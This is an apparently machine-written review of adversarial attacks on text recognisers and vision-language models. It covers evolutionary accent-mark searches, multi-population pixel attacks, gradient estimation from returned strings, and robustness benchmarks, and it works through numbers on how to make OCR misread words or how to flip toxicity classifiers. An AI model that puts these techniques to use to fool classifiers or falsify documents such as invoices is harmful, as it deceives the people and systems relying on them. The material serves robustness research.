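But one wrong character protects very little. Suppose a recogniser gets one digit wrong in an 11-digit phone number. A snooper who suspects this has 11 × 9 = 99 other numbers to try. If all 11 digits were wrong, there would be about 31 billion.

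### Errors that a dictionary can repair

Words give the snooper more help than digits do, because most strings of letters aren't words. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, used gradients to attack scene text recognisers, and their examples include both kinds of error:

| Text in the picture | Recogniser's output | Can a dictionary repair it? |
|---|---|---|
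| open | openn | Probably, since few words are as close as "open" |
| food | foud | Perhaps, but "four", "foul" and "found" are just as close |
| food | fool | No, because "fool" is a word |
| 2003 | 2020 | No, because both are possible years |

A dictionary-based spell checker corrects "openn" to "open", the word with the smallest edit distance. For "foud" there are several candidates, and a language model could use the surrounding text to choose among them. On a sign that reads "fast foud", the obvious choice is "food". The model might also flag "fast fool" as unlikely, although both words are in the dictionary.

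The success of an attack depends on its goal as well as the number of wrong letters. In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li and colleagues want the recogniser to misread every character, because a few errors leave most of the original word in the output. This suits someone who wants to hide text, but someone who wants to deceive a reader may prefer a single error that produces another real word, such as "now" instead of "not".

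The argument is also weak for licence plates. A plate's text can't be checked against a dictionary, and one wrong letter can produce another driver's plate. Checking the car's make and colour against the registration might reveal the mistake, but that requires information beyond the string itself.

### Why the altered pixels gather around one letter

Li and colleagues attribute the low number of errors partly to what they call attack pixel concentration. An earlier search optimises one objective for the whole word, and the pixels it alters tend to cluster in one place instead of spreading across all the characters.

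Suppose a recogniser is given an image of a sign that reads "OPEN" and assigns each correct letter a probability of 0.99. The search tries to lower the probability of the whole word, which is the product of the four letter probabilities.

| Change to the picture | Probability of "OPEN" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.961 |
| The O's probability falls to 0.01 | 0.0097 |
| After that, the O's falls further, to 0.005 | 0.0049 |
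| Or instead, the P's falls from 0.99 to 0.60 | 0.0059 |

After the first change, the recogniser already misreads the O, so the most useful next step would be to start on the P. But lowering the O's probability from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the total, while a much larger drop in the P's probability cuts it by only about 40%. The search picks the lower total, so it uses another pixel on a letter that is already wrong. If it can change only a few pixels, it may never get to the other letters.

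Many attacks also stop at the first error, because any error counts as success in an untargeted attack. Edit distance avoids both problems, but it gives the search no signal until a letter in the recogniser's output changes.

### One population for each character

Li and colleagues' method, Multi-Population Coevolution Search (MPCS), divides the overall goal into smaller ones, one for each character of the word. It evolves one population to make the recogniser misread the O, another for the P, and so on. In the example above, a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 would count as a large improvement for the P's population, whatever had happened to the O. The pixels spread over the word because each population needs some of its own.

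The final picture has to contain all these changes at once, and a set of pixels that works alone may stop working when the program adds the others. Li and colleagues call this problem joint perturbation shift. It happens because the part of the image that affects one letter overlaps with the part that affects the next, and many models also use the letters they have already recognised to help predict the next one.

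Imagine that the O's population has found a set of pixels, A, and the P's population has found two, B and C. The probabilities below are invented:

| Pixels added | Probability of O | Probability of P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.10 | 0.20 |

On its own, B is better than C because it lowers the P's probability further. Combined with A, however, B brings the O's probability back up to 0.80, so the recogniser probably reads the O correctly again. A and C together make it misread both letters. Two populations that evolved separately would still choose A and B.

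MPCS uses a coevolution energy function to keep the separate solutions working when they are in the same picture. "Coevolution" means that the populations evolve together, so the success of one depends on what the others contain. The simplest score with this effect would be the sum of all the letter probabilities with every change in place. A and B would then score 0.85, while A and C would score 0.30, so the search would choose C. MPCS may use a more elaborate function.

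Scoring every combination of candidates from four populations of 32 would take 32⁴, or about a million, queries. Coevolutionary searches usually avoid this by testing each candidate with only the current best members of the other populations, which would take 4 × 32 = 128 queries per generation. Each query also shows how the recogniser read every letter, so the program doesn't need a separate query for each goal.

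Li and colleagues report that MPCS outperformed earlier attacks in tests on recent scene text recognisers. The fairest measure of that advantage would be the share of characters the recogniser still reads correctly when each attack uses the same number of pixels and queries. An attack that changes every letter may need more pixels than one that stops at the first error, and more pixels are easier to see. The word "irreversible" applies only to the recogniser's output, since anyone who has the picture can try a different recogniser or read the text themselves.

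### When one wrong letter isn't enough

Other researchers have also begun to ask for more than one error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, changed the pixels of whole document pages and observed only the text that DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model for reading documents, returned. They estimated gradients from random changes instead of using evolution. To measure success, they compared the model's output before and after the attack with the ratio

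ρ = 2M / (length of first text + length of second text)

where M is the total length of the matching stretches. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. If a recogniser reads "OXFORD" as "OXFARD", five letters match and ρ = 10/12, or 0.83. The 2023 attack on scene text would count that as a success. Sun and colleagues required ρ to fall to 0.05 or lower, and none of the nine pages in their completed tests got there.

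The definition of success explains only part of the gap between 0% and 97%, because the model, the method and the length of the text also differ from those in the scene text studies. Matching stretches are easier to find in long texts, even unrelated ones, so 0.05 is a very strict limit for a page.

A strict limit is appropriate, though, for someone who wants to hide text. *AIRRI* (2026), like *The Best Protection is Attack*, aims for a display that people can read but machines can't. It tests three pixel attacks that use only the recognised string. All three gradually adjust a single altered image instead of evolving a population.

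## Does evolution find errors that other searches would miss?

On image classifiers, evolution can find errors that random changes miss. In one comparison, evolution fooled the classifier on every test image, while random changes fooled it on 60% to 70% of them. Boucher and colleagues report no comparison between their accent search and random placement, so it isn't clear how much of the damage required evolution. Attackers with full access to a recogniser can find errors faster by following gradients, which takes a few steps. Estimating gradients from returned text alone is much harder, and in a 2026 pilot study that method missed its target on all nine test pages.

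### What a search can prove

Let D(c) be the damage that a candidate c does, such as the edit distance it causes. The worst case for a sentence is the largest D(c) among all the alterations that the budget allows. A search tests some of these alterations and returns the most damaging one it finds, ĉ, so

D(ĉ) ≤ worst case

A successful search proves that an error exists and that the worst case is at least that bad, whatever method the search uses. For example, five accents cut the toxicity classifier's accuracy to 31.8%, and a better search on the same comments could only have lowered that figure.

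A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021), in *EvoBA*, attacked a small network that recognises handwritten digits. On 200 test images, they tried SimBA, an existing attack that changes pixels in random order and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the right answer. It fooled the network on 56% of the images. Someone who had tried only SimBA might have thought the network was robust on the other 44%, but EvoBA, the team's evolutionary attack, fooled it on all 200.

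SimBA changed each pixel by a fixed amount, while EvoBA could set it to any brightness. If an attack fails, we can therefore conclude only that its method found no error with the changes and number of queries it was allowed.

Proving that a model is robust requires showing that no permitted alteration causes an error. Mathematical proofs can do this, but Ilie and colleagues note that the methods cover only limited classes of models, scale poorly and need complete knowledge of the model's internals. Checking every alteration works when there are few. If none of the 2,993 ways of adding one accent to a 40-character sentence changes the transcription, the recogniser is robust to a single accent on that sentence in that font. With five accents, there are far too many combinations to check.

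### Would random accents do as much damage?

The results in *When Vision Fails* fit two explanations. TrOCR might misread accented text because it has rarely or never processed most of the marks, in which case almost any five marks would cause errors. Or it might handle most accents and fail only on particular combinations.

A test with random marks could separate them. It would use the same sentences, marks and budget as the original attack, and compare three methods:

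| Method | Queries per sentence | What heavy damage would show |
|---|---|---|
| One random set of five marks | 1 | Unfamiliar marks do harm almost anywhere |
| The worst of many random sets | 352 | Harmful combinations are common enough to find by luck |
| Differential evolution | 352 | Evolution adds something, if it clearly beats the worst random set |

The number of queries has to match. If the original search used 3,520 queries instead of 352, the random search should have 3,520 too.

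How well random search does depends on how common the harmful combinations are. If a share s of all combinations causes a certain amount of damage, then N random tries find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

| Share of combinations that are harmful | Chance of finding one in 352 tries | Chance of finding one in 3,520 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 97% |
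| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 30% |

Evolution can hardly improve on random search if one combination in 100 is harmful. But random search usually fails when only one in 10,000 is, so a method that builds on partial successes could do better.

This test would be easy to run, because Boucher and colleagues published their code. Each search already starts with random candidates, so the program could record the most damaging of them and compare it with the final result.

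### What random look-alikes did to other software

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence on random changes. Its attack, VIPER, replaces each character in a text with probability p, choosing a character that resembles the original. VIPER doesn't use the target system's output, so it isn't a search.

The team tried several sets of replacement characters. The simplest gives each letter a single accented version, such as "ĉ" for "c", so it resembles the accent attack. Another uses any Unicode character whose official description mentions the same letter, including some odd shapes.

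Randomly replacing 40% of characters cut the scores of three programs that label parts of speech to below 60% of normal. A model that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance when only 10% of characters changed. The simple accents hurt the software about as much as the odder replacements.

The accents barely affected people, though. Six annotators who retyped the sentences got 75% of the accented ones exactly right, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. Many of the mistakes were ordinary slips, such as the wrong kind of quotation mark.

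Most of these results probably occurred because the characters were unfamiliar to the systems. Eger and colleagues' systems worked from character codes, in which "ĉ" and "c" are different numbers. Their language model had learned almost nothing about what letters look like, and the characters it treated as most similar to "e" were mostly unrelated, many of them Chinese or Japanese. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) likewise describes VIPER as choosing characters on the assumption that systems rarely train on text outside the standard set.

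"ĉ" should disrupt a recogniser that works from pictures less than it disrupts a text model, because it shares most of its pixels with "c". Salesky and colleagues' test supports this: Arabic vowel marks hurt their rendered-text translator far less than the text model. Random accents might therefore do only moderate harm to TrOCR, but that is a guess from a different model and script.

### Hitting the word that matters

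Results on toxic comments suggest that a search can cause more errors than random changes. VIPER, which makes random changes, lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments when it replaced one character in ten, including falls too small to change the label. The accent search reversed about 64% of the correct labels with five marks. The systems and measures differ, so the gap is only suggestive.

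The effect depended heavily on which word VIPER happened to change. In one comment, altering a slur cut the total score from 3.29 to 0.11. In another, changing "he" to "ĥe" had almost no effect. Eger and colleagues listed 20 offensive words, and VIPER had altered at least one of them in 55% of the successful attacks.

Suppose a 100-character comment is toxic because of one five-letter word. If five accents are placed on random characters, there is a 23% chance that at least one lands on that word, whereas a search guided by the toxicity score can concentrate its accents there. This advantage should be largest on long comments, where random accents are most likely to miss.

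Random changes also mostly lowered toxicity scores rather than raising them. VIPER raised the score of only 3.2% of harmless comments, but the accent search got "Pic of the day Wednesday" labelled as toxic. Random changes probably cause such errors rarely, so a search would be more useful for finding them.

Unfamiliar characters don't explain every recognition error. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) altered black-and-white images of 100 four-letter words that Tesseract had read correctly. For around half of them, flipping a single pixel was enough to make Tesseract read a different English word. Stray dots are common in scans, so these errors must depend on where the dot falls. An attacker can easily find them without evolution by flipping each pixel of a small image in turn.

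### How much evolution adds on image classifiers

Ilie and colleagues compared evolution directly with random changes, though on image classifiers rather than text recognisers. Their method, EvoBA, starts with the clean image. In each generation it picks a pixel at random and makes between 10 and 40 copies of the image, each with a different random value for that pixel. It keeps the copy that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, then moves on to another pixel.

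The random attack restarts from the clean image every time and changes many pixels at once. Neither attack could change more than 100 values, with a colour pixel counting as three. The table also includes AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients. Its figures come from attacks on other networks, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Images | Method | Success rate | Average queries | Average values changed |
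|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | EvoBA | 100% | 301 | 29 |
| | Random changes | 60.5% | 576 | 94 |
| | AutoZOOM | 100% | 99 | – |
| Small colour photographs | EvoBA | 100% | 179 | 18 |
| | Random changes | 69.5% | 161 | 97 |
| | AutoZOOM | 100% | 86 | – |

Evolution found errors on the 30% to 40% of images where random changes failed, and it altered far fewer values. On the colour photographs, 18 values amount to about six pixels.

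With fewer than 112 queries per photograph, however, random changes had the higher success rate. They alter many pixels at once, so they quickly fool the classifier on the images where it is least robust, while EvoBA builds up its changes one pixel at a time. The accent search avoids this delay because each of its candidates can use the full budget of changes from the start.

These classifiers also returned confidence scores, so EvoBA could keep a change that lowered the correct class's score without changing the prediction. Evolution's advantage over random search could be smaller when a recogniser returns only text, but these experiments don't measure the difference.

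### Which kind of evolutionary search works best?

In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) compared three methods on classifiers of larger photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, keeps one candidate, adds random noise to it and keeps the new version if it is better. Natural Evolution Strategies (NES) also works on one candidate at a time, but uses the results of its trials to estimate which way to move. CMA-ES draws 25 candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes the distribution around the best of them, so later candidates are more likely to combine changes that worked together.

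The table gives the success rates against one network, ResNet-50. The limit is the largest change to any pixel value.

| Limit | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |

At the loose limit of 0.09, the choice of method hardly mattered. Each method fooled the network on a typical image with its first or second query, so random noise was enough. At 0.01, CMA-ES succeeded more than twice as often as NES. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, CMA-ES succeeded 77.1% of the time and the other two methods about 5%.

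An easy test can make a poor search look as good as a strong one. Counting any wrong character as a success is an easy test for a scene text attack, and random changes might also do well on it.

The comparison doesn't show why CMA-ES won, and Qiu and colleagues don't identify the cause. CMA-ES was the only one of the three methods with a population, but it also adapts to which changes work together. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, had also found CMA-ES best in a comparison that included a simple genetic algorithm. They ran every attack until it succeeded and judged it by how little it changed the image.

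CMA-ES isn't an obvious choice for accent marks, because it assumes that nearby numbers have similar effects, and the numbers assigned to the marks are only labels. Its success on pixels doesn't show that it would beat differential evolution on marks.

### What gradients add

With full access to a recogniser, one pass forward through the network and one pass back give the effect of every pixel at once.

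Gradients made two early attacks on text images fast and let the attacker choose the error.

*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* used gradients to make Tesseract misread words as their antonyms. The team downloaded Tesseract's parameters, rebuilt its recognition model in software that can compute gradients, and chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings. They drew the words in 16 common fonts and adjusted the pixels until Tesseract read the antonym. They had to limit the changes because Tesseract returns nothing when an image is too distorted.

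Xu and colleagues attacked five scene text recognisers and succeeded on nearly every image. Causing any error took an average of 1 to 13 steps, depending on the recogniser and the set of images. Changing two letters to ones chosen in advance took 14 to 61. The accent search, by comparison, makes at least 352 queries without controlling what the wrong reading will be.

Gradients from one model are less useful against another. Xu and colleagues submitted altered images made for two of their five recognisers to Baidu's commercial OCR service, and between 21% and 27% succeeded. When they tried images made for one of the five on the others, the rate ranged from 6% to 33%. An attacker who can't see inside the target may therefore do better by querying it directly.

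### Estimating a gradient from strings

Sun and colleagues tried to recover some of the benefit of gradients from the text that DeepSeek-OCR returns. Their attack minimises ρ, the similarity ratio between the model's output before and after the alteration. To estimate how ρ depends on the pixels, the program draws a random direction u, which contains one random number for each pixel value. It submits the image x with a small multiple of u added, then with the same multiple subtracted. With q directions, the estimate is

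ĝ = (1/q) × Σ [ρ(x + huᵢ) − ρ(x − huᵢ)] / (2h) × uᵢ

where h sets the size of the trial change and ρ(x) is the similarity for image x.

For a two-pixel image with h = 2 and u = (1.2, −0.5), adding 2u might give a similarity of 0.90 and subtracting it 0.98. The slope is then (0.90 − 0.98) / 4 = −0.02, and the estimate is −0.02 × (1.2, −0.5) = (−0.024, 0.010). The attack moves against the estimate to lower the similarity, so it brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. If both queries return the same string, the slope is zero and the pair adds nothing to the estimate.

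The Adam optimiser then turns the estimate into a step for each pixel, and the program cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, normally 8 of 255 brightness levels. With four directions, each round takes eight queries for the estimate and one to test the result. Twenty rounds, plus one query for the clean page, take at most 181 queries.

### Why the pilot may have failed

The attack missed its similarity limit on all nine pages of the pilot and never made the model output a chosen text. Attempts to do so on Chinese pages didn't change the output.

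One reason could be the size of the images. The team correctly points out that the number of queries per round doesn't depend on image size. However, the quality of the gradient estimate does. For a smooth function of d pixel values, the cosine of the angle between an estimate from q directions and the true gradient is typically about √(q/d), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A colour page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, so four directions give a cosine of about 0.001, which is barely better than a random direction.

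The settings may have made this worse by starting the attack with something close to random noise at nearly full strength. Adam's first step moves every pixel by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the estimated gradient. The learning rate here was 0.03 of the brightness range, or 7.65 levels, so the first step used almost all of the 8-level limit.

Comparing the attack with random noise would show whether the estimates helped. Sun and colleagues planned that control, along with blurring, JPEG compression and repeated queries of the clean page, but hadn't finished the runs.

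The failure is weak evidence of how robust DeepSeek-OCR is. Even if the attack worked on a quarter of all pages, it would fail on all nine pages of a random sample about 8% of the time. The attack also caused severe errors on a demonstration page outside the pilot, where the model's output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as it repeated one passage over and over and inserted parts of its own instructions. The matching stretches totalled only about 1,000 characters, so the similarity fell to 0.0571, just above the limit of 0.05.

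That output would be useless to anyone who needed the text, but it is also obviously wrong. Breaking a transcription seems much easier than making it include chosen text. In a demonstration of the targeted attack, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters and never included the requested phrase.

### Steering a caption with text alone

Evolution has had more success in producing chosen text, although on an easier task. In *Ask, Attend, Attack* (NeurIPS 2024), Zeng, Wang and colleagues attacked models that caption photographs. The attacker sees only the caption and tries to make the model produce a different one.

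The attack has three stages. First, an evolutionary search alters the photograph at random and collects words from the resulting captions, which the attacker uses to write the target caption. Next, a separate image model, run locally by the attacker, estimates which parts of the photograph matter most for that caption. Finally, differential evolution changes pixels, mainly in those parts, to bring the captioning model's output closer to the target. A local language model measures how close the two captions are in meaning.

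For the last stage, the team compared three searches. On METEOR, a 0-to-1 measure of how well the caption matches the target, unaltered photographs scored about 0.20.

| Search | Average rounds | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, guided by the best candidate | 46 | 0.70 |
| Differential evolution, starting from random candidates | 57 | 0.54 |
| Genetic algorithm | 15 | 0.33 |

The genetic algorithm stopped improving early, at a poor solution. It also used about a third as many rounds, so a fairer comparison would have restarted it several times. The result for the guided version is relevant to the accent attack, whose formula, as printed, starts from a random candidate.

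With 40 candidates, 46 rounds take about 1,800 queries, ten times as many as the DeepSeek-OCR pilot allowed. The changes were also much larger, averaging up to 25 brightness levels per value, compared with a maximum of 8. The attacker also chose a target that the model was already close to producing. When the team tried "a giraffe is eating grass", which used words from outside the collected list, the resulting caption was "a person is cutting a piece of food".

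Someone who wants to change an amount on an invoice can't choose an easier target in this way. The false amount also has to be exact, whereas an attack on a caption can succeed with different wording.

### Marks suit evolution, and pixels often suit gradients

Evolution is well suited to choosing accents because an accent is either present or absent. Estimating a gradient requires comparing slightly larger and smaller versions of the same change, which is impossible with an accent. Evolution only compares complete candidates, so it can swap one mark for another. It also suits attacks that may change only a few pixels, as in the scene text attacks, because the main problem is choosing which pixels to change. Random search requires nothing more than evolution does, so it remains the baseline to beat.

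When the attacker can change every pixel slightly, a gradient estimate can use all of them at once. It works best if the system returns confidence scores, since almost any small change then alters the score. But even on pixels, gradient estimates don't always need fewer queries. AutoZOOM needed fewer than EvoBA on small images, but on larger photographs it averaged 1,695 to EvoBA's 1,242, again on different networks.

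With string-only access, the length of the text matters too. One wrong character lowers ρ by 0.025 in a 40-character sentence, but by only about 0.0001 in a page of 7,775 characters. A long page also contains more letters whose reading a small change might alter, which makes gradient estimates steadier. On a single word, most pairs of queries would return the same string, so a search that makes larger jumps has a better chance of finding an error.

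Evolutionary search and gradient estimation can also overlap. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* evolves a plus or minus sign for each pixel value to approximate the signs of the gradient, then shifts every pixel a small step in the evolved direction. Qiu and colleagues note that evolution strategies amount to estimating a gradient from random trials. The kind of change an attacker can make and the detail in the system's output matter more to the attacker than whether the method is called evolutionary.

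## Do current vision-language models misread altered text too?

Current vision-language models misread some altered text that people read easily. Nobody appears to have published an evolutionary search over combining marks against a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether a few well-chosen accents would fool them. The evidence is indirect because it comes from studies that changed the text in other ways, used no search, or attacked older models.

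A few studies come close to answering this question. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025) used Boucher and colleagues' accent search, but on a document model from 2022. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) evolves attacks on vision-language models, but it varies pixels and the vectors that represent text, not characters. Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR with estimated gradients and knew of no earlier attack on an OCR vision-language model that used only the returned text.

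### Words cut up and overlaid

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested nine models on cut-up or overlaid text. For Chinese, they cut the characters of 100 four-character idioms in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters. For English, they split 100 eight-letter words in half and overlaid the halves in different colours. For "hardware", they printed "ware" in green over "hard" in red.

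Ten native speakers read every item correctly. The models read almost none of the idioms, even with the most helpful of three prompts. Two of the prompts explained how the characters had been combined. The table gives each model's best result on each measure. Similarity is the ratio ρ that Sun and colleagues used, so an answer that gets one of the four characters right scores about 25%.

| Reader | Idioms exactly right | Average similarity |
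|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0% | 24.4% |
| Two LLaVA models | 0% | 0.6% |
| People | 100% | – |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the English words, about 20%, with a prompt that described the word as eight letters long and made of two fused halves. The prompt called the halves "diagonally fused", which doesn't match the overlay and may have lowered accuracy. No model read "hardware" or "checksum", but the models read "keyboard" correctly in 56% of the tests.

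The paper describes the models as near-perfect on clean text but gives no scores for it. The missing scores matter most for the weaker models, since a LLaVA model that scores 0% on cut-up Chinese may be unable to read ordinary Chinese either. They matter less for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which can certainly read both languages.

The study shows that strong models from 2025 could fail on text people can read. But it altered every character of every item, while the accent attack adds at most five marks to a whole sentence. A model could fail all of Zhang and colleagues' tests and still correctly read a sentence with a stray tilde. The AdvSpot benchmark in *ArmorOCR* (2026), which includes characters with split or missing strokes, has the same limitation.

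### When a model writes the word it expects

Newer models still make mistakes with readable text. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture of a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6-Astra and Qwen-3.8-Max, answered "grito", the Spanish word for "shout", on all three attempts. They apparently gave the word that suited the bubble instead of the letters in it.

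Three people had to answer each question correctly before the team accepted it. Qwen-3.8-Max answered 62.7% of the OCR questions correctly at least once in three tries, and GPT-6-Astra answered 58.0%. The models misread ordinary text far less often than these figures suggest, because the team removed questions that models found easy.

A model that tends to write the expected word would often still read a word correctly when accents are added. If "train" has a stray mark over the "a", the expected word is still "train". Accents fooled TrOCR despite its language-trained decoder, but a current model has learned far more about language and can use the whole sentence as context. A genetic search would probably succeed more often on names, serial numbers and prices, where the context doesn't favour one reading. It might also find a mark that turns one plausible word into another.

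### Average and worst-case accuracy under corruption

In practice, blur and poor lighting are much more common than accents. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, measured how well 18 systems answered questions about degraded images of text. Sixteen were vision-language models, and the other two passed the output of an OCR program to a language model.

The benchmark has 812 questions. Of these, 482 are about documents, receipts, signs, handwriting and similar text, and 330 are about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The team applied five corruptions (glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow) at three strengths each, which makes 15 conditions. Let A be a model's accuracy on clean pictures and A(c) its accuracy under condition c. The two main measures are

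average retention = the mean over all c of min(A(c) / A, 1)

worst-case retention = the smallest A(c) / A

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly on clean pictures and 60% under its most harmful corruption has a worst-case retention of 0.75. The table gives results for six of the systems on charts, tables and diagrams. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

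| Model | Clean accuracy | Average retention | Worst-case retention | Accuracy under the worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking | 69.7% | 0.977 | 0.870 | 60.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.5% | 0.941 | 0.650 | 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.5% | 0.912 | 0.738 | 40.9% |

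Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy of all 18 systems but fell well below Gemini-3-Flash under the worst corruption. The smaller InternVL model also kept more of its accuracy than the larger one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that higher clean accuracy doesn't guarantee greater robustness.

In the published figures for the 18 systems, the correlation between clean accuracy and worst-case retention is about 0.7 on ordinary text (documents, signs and receipts), but close to zero on charts, tables and diagrams. Someone choosing a model to read plain text could therefore use clean accuracy as a rough guide to how well the model reads blurred text.

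It is only a rough guide, though. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) compared models on the script used for Hindi. DeepSeek-OCR was within a few points of the others on clean images, but its character error rate rose to 111.8% on blurred ones. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add more wrong characters than the correct text contains. The same blur barely affected EasyOCR, a conventional OCR program.

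### Why "worst case" means something else here

Worst-case retention averages results over pictures that all have the same corruption, but an attacker can choose a different alteration for each picture. Suppose a model correctly answers one question about each of four clean pictures, but blur makes it fail on the first two and snow makes it fail on the other two. Accuracy is 50% under either corruption, so worst-case retention is 0.5. An attacker who blurs the first two pictures and adds snow to the others makes the model fail on all four.

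In general, if a(i, c) is 1 when the model is right on picture i under corruption c and 0 when it is wrong, then

mean over i of [smallest a(i, c) over c] ≤ smallest over c of [mean over i of a(i, c)]

The left side is the accuracy left after an attacker picks the worst of the 15 conditions for each picture. The right side is the figure used to calculate worst-case retention. The benchmark's results can therefore overstate, but not understate, how much accuracy would survive such an attacker. The team could calculate the left side from its saved answers without rerunning any model.

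Even the left side would cover only 15 fixed conditions. A search could also vary the pattern of the snow or combine corruptions. In a pilot with GPT-5.1, coarse pixels and snow together cut accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, nearly twice the sum of their separate losses. Other pairs cut accuracy by less than the sum of their separate losses. An evolutionary search could exploit the more harmful pairs.

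The benchmark also tests question answering rather than transcription, so a model can misread a word and still answer correctly, or read every word and make a mistake in arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues left out heavy pixelation because it made characters unrecognisable, but they didn't test whether people could answer the questions from the remaining corrupted pictures. People may make some of the same errors when the corruption is strongest.

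### Right once, but not every time

An attacker needs only one misreading, so a model that reads almost everything correctly can still be an easy target. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference consistency makes, using a benchmark of 544 simple questions in families of four closely related variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

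The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all variants in a family. Yet they solved every family when one success in four tries was enough, so most of their errors came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

These lapses are what a search looks for. If each altered version of a sentence had an independent 3% chance of being misread, an attacker who tried 352 versions would find at least one misreading with probability

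1 − 0.97³⁵² ≈ 99.998%

Real errors aren't independent. A model might read every version of one sentence correctly and fail on most versions of another, and then extra tries would help much less. The 3% also comes from questions that Kelly and colleagues selected because at least one model had got them wrong, so it isn't an estimate for accented sentences. But the calculation shows why 97% on a benchmark is weak evidence that a search would fail.

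Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than on text and symbols. This suggests that a model can't easily correct a misread picture by reasoning for longer. But the category includes counting objects and judging colours as well as reading, so misread letters must account for less than 73% of the errors, and possibly much less.

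### Accents in a document's text

Of these experiments, only Nguyen Tien and Le's used the accent search. They attacked models that extract information, such as the total on a bill, from forms and receipts. An OCR program first reads the page. The model then receives the words, the coordinates of a box around each word or line, and in most cases an image of the page.

The attack could move the boxes, alter the pixels inside them and change the text. Each moved box had to overlap the original by at least 0.6, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box moved sideways by a quarter of its width just meets this limit, since (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

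The team used gradients from LayoutLMv3 to choose where the boxes should go, then tried the altered documents on other models. These are the falls in F1, in percentage points, on a set of scanned forms when all three kinds of change were combined:

| Model | Boxes moved at random | Boxes moved using gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 | 40.8 | 55.5 |
| GeoLayoutLM | 49.1 | 53.6 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
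| ERNIE-Layout | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (no picture) | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The largest drop was 55.5 points. The paper's introduction gives the maximum as 29.18, but that is the figure for LayoutLMv3. Moving the boxes at random caused most of the drop in nearly every case, so these models are fragile even without a search for the worst boxes. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025, dropped only 3.4 points on the forms and 6.8 on a set of receipts. It might have dropped further if the team had designed the attack for it.

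In a separate test, Nguyen Tien and Le changed only the text. Replacing 10% of characters at random lowered LayoutLMv3's F1 by 7.3 points on the forms and 7.1 on a set of receipts, while the accent search lowered it by 16.8 and 22.4. The search did more harm, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from searching, because it also added marks instead of swapping letters. Testing random marks would have separated the two effects, as it would have for TrOCR.

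The team also added the accents to the OCR program's output, not to the image, so LayoutLMv3 received them as character codes, much as CANINE did. An attacker could print the accents on a real receipt, but they would reach the model in this form only if the OCR program transcribed them faithfully. The team left models that read the page directly, such as Qwen-VL, for future work.

### Are unfamiliar characters the cause?

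TrOCR may have made these errors because its training data contained few of the 73 marks. If so, current models might have the same weakness, because most of those marks are still rare in ordinary text. GlotOCR Bench allows a partial test, since it measures how accuracy varies with how common a script is. Kargaran and colleagues gave 14 models clean pictures of sentences in 158 scripts and counted a transcription as accurate if its character error rate was at most 5%.

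The models averaged 87.6% on the Latin alphabet, 60.0% on nine other widely used scripts and 2.3% on the remaining 148. When they failed on a rare script, they usually still returned text. Averaged over all scripts, 68.4% of transcriptions were mainly in the wrong script, often a familiar one that looked similar. The models made similar mistakes within the Latin alphabet, frequently reading the Icelandic letter "þ" as "p".

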